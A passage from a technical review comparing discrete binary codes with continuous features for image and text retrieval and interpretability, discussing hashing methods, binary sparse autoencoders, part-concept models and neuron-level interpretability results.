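| NUS-WIDE | 79.8 | 75.7 | 74.0 | 70.6 |
| Flickr25K | 76.3 | 69.1 | 76.5 | 74.3 |

On CIFAR10, 16-bit codes trained on the collection are more accurate in a search by class than the original 768-number features. This is possible because the original features also record differences within a class, which lowers their accuracy in this kind of search. Moummad and colleagues show an example from a different backbone, SimDINOv2, where the query is a picture of a zebra. The original features mostly found pictures that looked nearly identical to the query, while the 16-bit code found varied pictures of zebras.

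Learned bits are better for search than arbitrary ones. With a frozen DINOv3 backbone and 256 bits, CroVCA scored 87.6 on ImageNet100, compared with 77.7 for the same small network with random weights and 85.9 for the original features. But each bit doesn't need to follow a single direction in the data for search to work well. *Hashing-Baseline* applies a random rotation that mixes the main directions. On SimDINOv2 at 64 bits, this rotation raised the score on all four collections, for example from 81.5 to 84.0 on CIFAR10. Moummad and colleagues explain that it spreads the variance more evenly over the bits.

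### Do short codes favour classes over attributes?

Results for CroVCA trained on each collection suggest that short codes might keep a picture's class but lose its other attributes. DINOv2 gains three points on CIFAR10, where each picture has one class, and loses seven on Flickr25K, where a picture can have several labels. This would fit the training loss, which can favour bits for classes over bits for single attributes.

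Code length cannot explain the loss on Flickr25K, because codes of 32 and 64 bits did no better, scoring 69.1 and 68.2. When Moummad and colleagues trained the 16-bit code on ImageNet instead, it matched the original features on Flickr25K and lost two points on CIFAR10, reversing the earlier pattern. Even the untrained code did better on Flickr25K than the code trained on Flickr25K. The loss therefore seems to come from adapting DINOv2 to that dataset's 4,000 training images. Two other backbones, DeiT and SWAG, which were pre-trained with labels, gained about three points each on Flickr25K with 16 bits.

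The best evidence on code length comes from an experiment that varied only the number of bits, with a small DINOv3 model as the frozen backbone.

| Collection | 256 bits | 64 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 93.2 | 92.1 | 85.9 |
| ImageNet100 | 89.5 | 87.2 | 80.7 |
| COCO | 87.3 | 85.4 | 78.6 |
| NUS-WIDE | 77.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Flickr25K | 75.8 | 77.4 | 77.3 |

Shortening the code from 256 to 16 bits lowered scores by seven to nine points on the two collections with one class per image. On the other three, scores fell by nine points, five points and not at all. If short codes preserved class information best, we would expect smaller drops on the collections with one class per image than on the others.

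Newer results with class labels slightly support the other side. *Beyond Post-Quantization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forms the code inside a vision transformer, in a separate vector that each layer refines, instead of adding it at the end. Going from 16 to 64 bits raised its score by 3.7 points on CIFAR10, 4.2 on 100 ImageNet classes and 5.4 on NUS-WIDE. The gain was largest on NUS-WIDE, which has several labels per picture, but the differences between datasets are small.

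A short code can also score poorly because of how the network was trained rather than because it has too few bits. Wang and colleagues first reached an mAP of only 33.3 with 12-bit codes on 200 bird species, although 8 bits are enough to give each species its own code. When they trained the network with extra outputs and discarded those outputs afterwards, 12-bit codes reached 72.2 and 48-bit codes reached 84.0.

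Retrieval benchmarks whose images have several labels are a poor test of whether codes capture attributes. In NUS-WIDE, two pictures count as a match if they share at least one label. If the query shows a person with a dog on a beach, any picture of a beach counts as a match, so a code can score well without capturing the person or the dog. Chance scores are also high. When Moummad and colleagues removed the coding rate from CroVCA's training and the codes collapsed, the score on Flickr25K was still 54, compared with 11 on CIFAR10, where each image has only one label.

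Identifying one of 100 equally common classes takes 6.6 bits, so a 16-bit code would have up to 9.4 bits left to describe attributes that vary within a class. Those bits might encode people, backgrounds or nothing nameable. Repeating the search among tench pictures with 16-bit and 256-bit CroVCA codes and with the original features could test this. If short codes preserve class information better than these attributes, the 16-bit code should lose much more accuracy on that search than on a search by class.

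## Are discrete codes easier to interpret than continuous features?

Searching with the 256 bits of BITS instead of its 768 real numbers lowers performance by only about three points. The bits would have another advantage if they were easier to understand. Zaher and colleagues did not test this, but other researchers have turned continuous features into discrete ones in language models, text embeddings, and image and video models. In their experiments, discarding the strength of each feature did not reliably make the whole code easier to read. The number of features on at once and what else the code could record mattered at least as much.

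### What a threshold removes

Suppose a continuous feature is near 0.9 for pictures of people, between 0.1 and 0.4 for pictures of statues, dogs and tall plants, and 0 for everything else. The pictures with the highest values would show only people, so someone who looked at those would call the feature "person". But a classifier would also use the lower values, which that name doesn't explain. A bit has no intermediate values, so a random sample of the pictures with a 1 gives a fair impression of what the 1 stands for.

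*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature in a small language model that responds to explanatory comments inside Python programs at most levels of activation, but to many unrelated kinds of text at the lowest levels. A feature's exact strength can also carry additional information. In principle, its first decimal digit could encode whether a person is present and its second whether it is raining, whereas a single bit can encode only one of these.

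The argument against thresholds is that many properties come in degrees. A person can fill 2% of a picture or 90% of it, but a bit records only whether the share is above a cutoff. If a property follows a normal distribution and the cutoff is at its mean, the bit preserves only 64% of the variance. The bit can also flip between views of the same picture, especially when the value is close to the cutoff. In the same case, if the values from two views correlate at 0.9, the bit differs between them 14% of the time.

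Other bits can record the lost detail, but they aren't always easy to interpret. Suppose the person in a picture is absent, small, medium or large, coded as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The left bit means "medium or large", but the right bit is 1 for small and large people, which isn't a natural category. Three bits for "at least small", "at least medium" and "large" would be easier to interpret, but neighbouring bits would correlate at 0.58 if the four sizes were equally common. BITS discourages such correlations through its coding rate, but its cross-entropy discourages the right bit of the two-bit code, whose value changes at all three boundaries between sizes instead of one.

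BITS would allow a direct comparison of discrete codes and continuous features, because each bit is a thresholded logit. Researchers could measure how well each attribute predicts the logit and the bit. If attributes explained a larger share of the variance in the bits than in the logits, thresholding would have removed mostly variation that the attributes don't explain.

### Sparse autoencoders with on/off features

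Quirke and colleagues made this kind of comparison in language models. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, each active feature has a strength, which is the weight of its dictionary vector in the reconstruction. They kept only the k strongest features, for example 32, and set each one's strength to 1, so the reconstruction became a plain sum of dictionary vectors. They made the same change to transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input.

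The readability test used 100 features sampled from each of four layers. A language model described each feature based on 40 pieces of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts had activated the feature. Averaged over features, the binary transcoders scored at least as well as the continuous ones in every layer and for every k.

The binary features' advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was on. Continuous features then scored slightly higher. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was on for more than half of all tokens (words or word fragments), and the researchers found no pattern in those tokens. No continuous feature in that layer was on for more than 10% of tokens.

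Weighting features by how often they are on can greatly change their average readability. Suppose nine features are each on for 1% of tokens and have a readability score of 0.9, while a tenth is on for 51% and has a score of 0.3. The plain average is 0.84, but the weighted average is only 0.39 because the tenth feature accounts for 85% of all activations.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that information normally held in weak activations moves into these very frequent features when strengths are no longer available. If so, the threshold moves the unreadable information rather than removing it. The unreadable features do seem to affect the model's predictions. The researchers sorted features by readability into groups with about the same number of activations, then switched off one group at a time. Nearly all groups had the same effect on the predictions, and only two groups of very readable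 features had a larger one.

In a different test, a classifier had to recognise a concept from only a few features. Binary features scored higher than continuous ones in three of four layers, for example 66.9 compared with 60.3 in layer 9, and lower in the first layer. A few on/off features can therefore be quite informative about a concept even if the code as a whole is no easier to describe.

The readability scores may not compare binary and continuous features fairly. Chen found that in tests with marked words, the number of marks can reveal the answer. The two kinds of features may mark different numbers of words.

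### Bits that are on for half of all images

The average bit in BITS splits the images about 32 to 68, so all its bits are frequent by the standards of a sparse autoencoder. A plain average of the bits' interpretability is therefore close to a frequency-weighted one, and no large group of rare, readable features raises it. Of the language-model results, the frequency-weighted comparison applies best to BITS, and binary features had no advantage in it.

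In a sparse model, a feature that is on for half of all inputs is unusual and may be capturing whatever the other features miss. But training in BITS pushes every bit towards that rate, so a high frequency there doesn't indicate a problem.

Frequent bits are still harder to describe. An evenly split bit has 1 bit of entropy, about twelve times the 0.08 bits of a feature that is on for 1% of images, so a good description of it has to account for more uncertainty. It is also less clear which images to describe, because the ones with something in common could be either the half where the bit is on or the half where it is off, whereas a rare bicycle feature being off just means there is no bicycle.

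A full code also takes longer to read. If each of the 256 bits were 1 for half the images, a typical image would have about 128 bits set to 1. Even if every bit had a perfect name, the description would be a list of about 128 properties.

### Sixteen bits for a text

Bits can be on often and still have a recognisable meaning, at least in some contexts. *ISBC* (Iacus and Qi, 2026) compresses text embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent whole texts, into 16 bits. The embedding model stays frozen, a small network produces the bits, and a linear decoder reconstructs the embedding from them. Other terms in the loss keep about six bits on per text, discourage correlations between bits, and make all bits come on about equally often. Without the equal-frequency term, the code collapsed in all three training runs, so that every text had the same six bits on.

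In a collection of 127,600 news items, each bit is on for 34% to 40% of the texts. This gives entropies of 0.92 to 0.97, similar to the average in BITS. Iacus and Qi then compared code patterns that differ in only one bit. Among pairs with at least 100 texts per pattern, they chose the pair whose less common pattern had the most texts, without looking at labels or content.

| | Bit 8 off | Bit 8 on |
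|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 1,050 | 1,224 |
| Labelled as sports | 97% | 99% |
| Mention a touchdown or quarterback | 1.6% | 45.8% |
| Mention a home run or inning | 23.9% | 1.5% |

In one pair of 16-bit codes that differ only in bit 8, that bit separates American football from baseball and other sports. The pair was chosen without regard to content, so it is better evidence than a gallery of selected examples. But bit 8 is on for at least a third of all the news items, far more than are about football, so the name "American football" fits only in this context, and a reader would have to know the other 15 bits before using it.

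In another experiment, which comes closer to testing for reusable factors, Iacus and Qi trained a new code on 111,000 texts from nine collections and examined the ten most common bit patterns. Two of these patterns differ only in bit 11, and the texts assigned to them are almost all tweets about airlines. Of these tweets, 77% are negative when the bit is off and 46% when it is on, and the negative share is higher with the bit off for all six airlines. If the direction of the difference were random for each airline, all six would agree about 3% of the time.

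The difference also appeared in tweets not used in training. Iacus and Qi fixed only three of the other bits there, and the shares of negative tweets were 68% and 40%. The effect is modest, though. Within the two original patterns, bit 11 removes about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about whether a tweet is negative, compared with 0.53 for the reusable bit in the example with 100 tench and 100 horn pictures.

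The short code also loses information. A simple classifier identified a news item's category with 85.6% accuracy from the bits and 91.1% from the original embedding, averaged over the four categories. The bits explained 16.0% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 24.5% for the best 16 real numbers. If those numbers were independent and normally distributed, recording only whether each was above or below its mean would reduce the variance explained to 15.6%, so the loss is about as large as expected from thresholding alone.

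Iacus and Qi also measured how much information a sparse autoencoder carries in the strengths of its active features. With six active features per text, the autoencoder explained 21.6% of the variance. When they discarded the strengths, kept only which features were active, and refitted the decoder, it explained 14.1%. About a third of the explained variance therefore depended on the strengths.

The bits are also unstable, since retraining on the same embeddings changed which texts had a given bit on. Across five embedding models, many bits had counterparts with related content, but the groups of texts with identical codes overlapped little. Agreement between pairs of models on these groups ranged from 0.05 to 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

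### Part concepts from a continuous image model

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the lost detail by separating what a part is from how it looks. It describes a picture with part concepts, such as a wheel or a beak, which it learns without labels from frozen DINOv2 features.

DINOv2 produces a feature vector for each patch of an image. DisParQ combines features from several of DINOv2's layers on a grid of 32 by 32 locations and compares them with 1,024 learned vectors, one per concept. It selects the 16 concepts that match the image best on average, then assigns each location exactly one concept, the closest of the 16.

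For each selected concept, DisParQ averages the features over the concept's region and subtracts the concept's vector. It rounds the difference to a discrete code, called an attribute, which might record the type of wheel in the picture. A small decoder learns to predict DINOv2's vector for the whole picture from the concepts, their locations and their attributes.

The full description takes 5,792 bits, more than 22 times as many as a BITS code. Only 160 of these bits encode which concepts are present, while 4,096 encode where they are and 1,536 encode how they look.

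On ImageNet, a linear probe reached 83.2% on the decoder's output and 83.4% on the original DINOv2 vector, so a fully discrete description can evidently preserve almost everything this task requires. But Pardyl and colleagues found that concepts and their locations are not enough without attributes. On PartImageNet, a collection of pictures with labelled parts, removing the attributes from a trained model lowered the probe's accuracy by 12.2 points, even though the decoder received as much further training as the version with attributes.

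Rounding the attributes did little harm by comparison. Real-valued attributes raised accuracy by only 0.5 points over the standard 96 bits per concept, and 6-bit attributes lowered it by 1.7 points. Discrete codes therefore lose little accuracy here as long as they have enough bits to encode appearance. But the attributes are much harder to read than the concepts. Each is a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 63, and similar lists often belong to the same class. In one example, the four animal heads with attributes closest to those of a leopard's head all belonged to leopards. As in the binary autoencoders, a readable part of the code seems to depend on a less readable part that holds the remaining information.

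### Do the concepts keep their meaning across classes?

PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 part labels, so a label such as "head of a four-legged animal" covers many classes. Pardyl and colleagues described each of 3,524 labelled regions by the concepts it contains. For each region, they then ranked the regions of all other pictures by their similarity to it. A result counted as correct if it showed the same part.

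The table compares DisParQ with several sparse autoencoders and with versions of PIP-Net and ProtoQuant trained without labels. PIP-Net and ProtoQuant are methods that learn typical image patches. The table also includes a reference ranking based only on which parts tend to occur in the same pictures. For the head of a four-legged animal, this ranking puts the heads, bodies, feet and tails of such animals first, in random order.

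| Description of the region | First result correct | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| DisParQ, concepts | 79.7% | 30.5 |
| ProtoQuant | 79.2% | 22.7 |
| PIP-Net | 66.6% | 27.0 |
| Best sparse autoencoder | 58.3% | 18.1 |
| DisParQ, attributes only | 78.9% | 16.3 |
| DisParQ, concepts, then attributes | 82.4% | 57.3 |
| Reference ranking | 43.9% | 44.7 |
| Random order | 4.6% | 4.9 |

DisParQ's first result is correct far more often than the reference ranking's, so its concepts identify parts and not just kinds of animal or vehicle. Over the whole ranking, though, the reference does better, possibly because DisParQ divides a part among several concepts. Suppose 100 of 1,900 regions show heads, and four concepts each mark a different quarter of the heads and nothing else. A search from one head would rank the 24 others with the same concept first and scatter the remaining 75 randomly among the other regions.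 The first result would always be correct, but the average precision would be only about 31%.

This explanation is incomplete. When Pardyl and colleagues used attributes to order regions that already shared a concept, mAP rose to 57.3. If each concept marked only one kind of part, the order of these regions would not affect mAP. Some concepts must therefore appear in regions with different part labels, and the attributes help to tell those regions apart.

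The test is still a more direct check of reuse than the example pictures for BITS. People labelled the parts independently of the model, every large enough region counts, and a concept that misses a part or marks the wrong one lowers the score. However, the ranking includes other pictures of the query's own class, and a search from a leopard's head that finds another leopard's head is no evidence of reuse across classes. Leaving out those pictures would make the test stricter.

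Pardyl and colleagues also showed 120 people example patches for a concept and a new picture with four marked regions, and asked which region, if any, fitted the concept. Participants agreed with the model 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and about 52% for CFM, a sparse autoencoder built on features that relate images to text. Guessing among the four regions would give 25%.

DisParQ scored 69% to PIP-Net's 53% on PartImageNet, but its lead on birds was not significant. On PartImageNet, participants gave all three methods similarly low ratings for how consistent the example patches looked. The study only tested concepts among the four most important for a model's prediction, so the results may not apply to all 1,024. But they show that people can learn many of these concepts from examples and recognise them in new pictures, which nobody has shown for the bits of BITS.

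DisParQ discretized DINOv2's features after the model had finished training, so the experiment is evidence that a continuous model already contains parts that recur across classes. It does not show that training with binary codes creates reusable factors.

DisParQ's concepts are also very different from balanced bits. Each picture has 16 of the 1,024 concepts, so the average concept occurs in 1.6% of pictures and has an entropy of about 0.12 bits. Each concept also has a location in the picture, so a viewer can see what it refers to. A bit for "indoors" or "in flight" describes the whole picture, so a method that looks for parts might never find it.

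### Sparse autoencoders for images

Sparse autoencoders are the main continuous alternative to discrete codes. Researchers usually apply them to each image patch separately, and several features can share a location. Pardyl and colleagues trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same DINOv2 features, with dictionaries of 1,024 to 49,152 features. With the best of them, the top result showed the same part in 58.3% of searches, well below DisParQ's rate.

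This gap is weak evidence about the effect of discreteness, because DisParQ also differs from the autoencoders in other ways. One term in its training encourages neighbouring locations with similar features to share a concept. Pardyl and colleagues tested how this term affects the overlap between each labelled part and its best-matching concept, averaged over all pictures that contain either. In a simplified version of DisParQ, the overlap was 15.1% with the term and 7.2% without it. The autoencoders, which have no such term, scored between 4.4% and 9.8%. Much of DisParQ's advantage on this measure may therefore come from forming coherent regions, which a continuous method could also do.

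The search for parts also considers only which features occur in a region, not how strong they are. This is reasonable for comparing vocabularies, but it leaves out an advantage of continuous features. A user can sort pictures by a continuous feature's strength, or set a strict threshold for one purpose and a loose one for another. Neither is possible once a model has reduced the feature to a bit.

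### Symbols from a video model

A discrete code can also make a continuous model easier to test, even if the code itself is not readable. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) attaches such a code to V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video. The model stays frozen, and a small network replaces each of its feature vectors with the nearest of eight learned vectors, whose index serves as a symbol.

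Liu compared how often each symbol occurred in videos of actions chosen to differ in grasp angle, object shape or movement timing. The frequencies differed significantly in all three comparisons, but the symbols carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the action. For two equally common actions, this is about as informative as a yes/no answer that is right 61% to 70% of the time.

The actions mostly shared the same symbols and differed in how often each symbol occurred. Liu attributes this to V-JEPA 2 and suggests that the model represents different actions as variations on a common core rather than as separate categories. The code could also be the cause. Only five of its eight symbols were in use, which may be too few to separate actions that the continuous features distinguish clearly. A linear probe on the continuous features would help decide between these explanations.

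Liu argues that any structure in the symbols must come from the video model, because the added network never receives labels and cannot change the model. The information does come from the video model, but the added network sets the boundaries between symbols. Dividing the same features at random would probably also produce symbols whose frequencies differ between actions. Liu acknowledges that the tests do not establish what any symbol means.

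### Reading single neurons

Much of this work assumes that the individual numbers inside a network are hard to interpret. In 2025, Quirke and colleagues described it as common knowledge that most neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Two publications from late 2026 challenge this view for language models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about nine in ten neurons of one open model have a single main function, if one considers positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reports that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

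If these findings hold more widely, a continuous network may need much less translation than researchers assumed. They also suggest how a threshold could make a feature harder to interpret. Suppose a neuron has one function when its value is positive, another when it is negative, and none near zero. A threshold at zero would give strongly negative and slightly negative activations the same bit, mixing the neuron's second function with cases where it does nothing. Separating both functions from those cases would take two thresholds and three values.

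It is unclear how far this applies to images. In the crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues, automatic descriptions fit image units poorly, but this does not settle the question because the poor fit may reflect both the limits of short descriptions and units that respond to several things.
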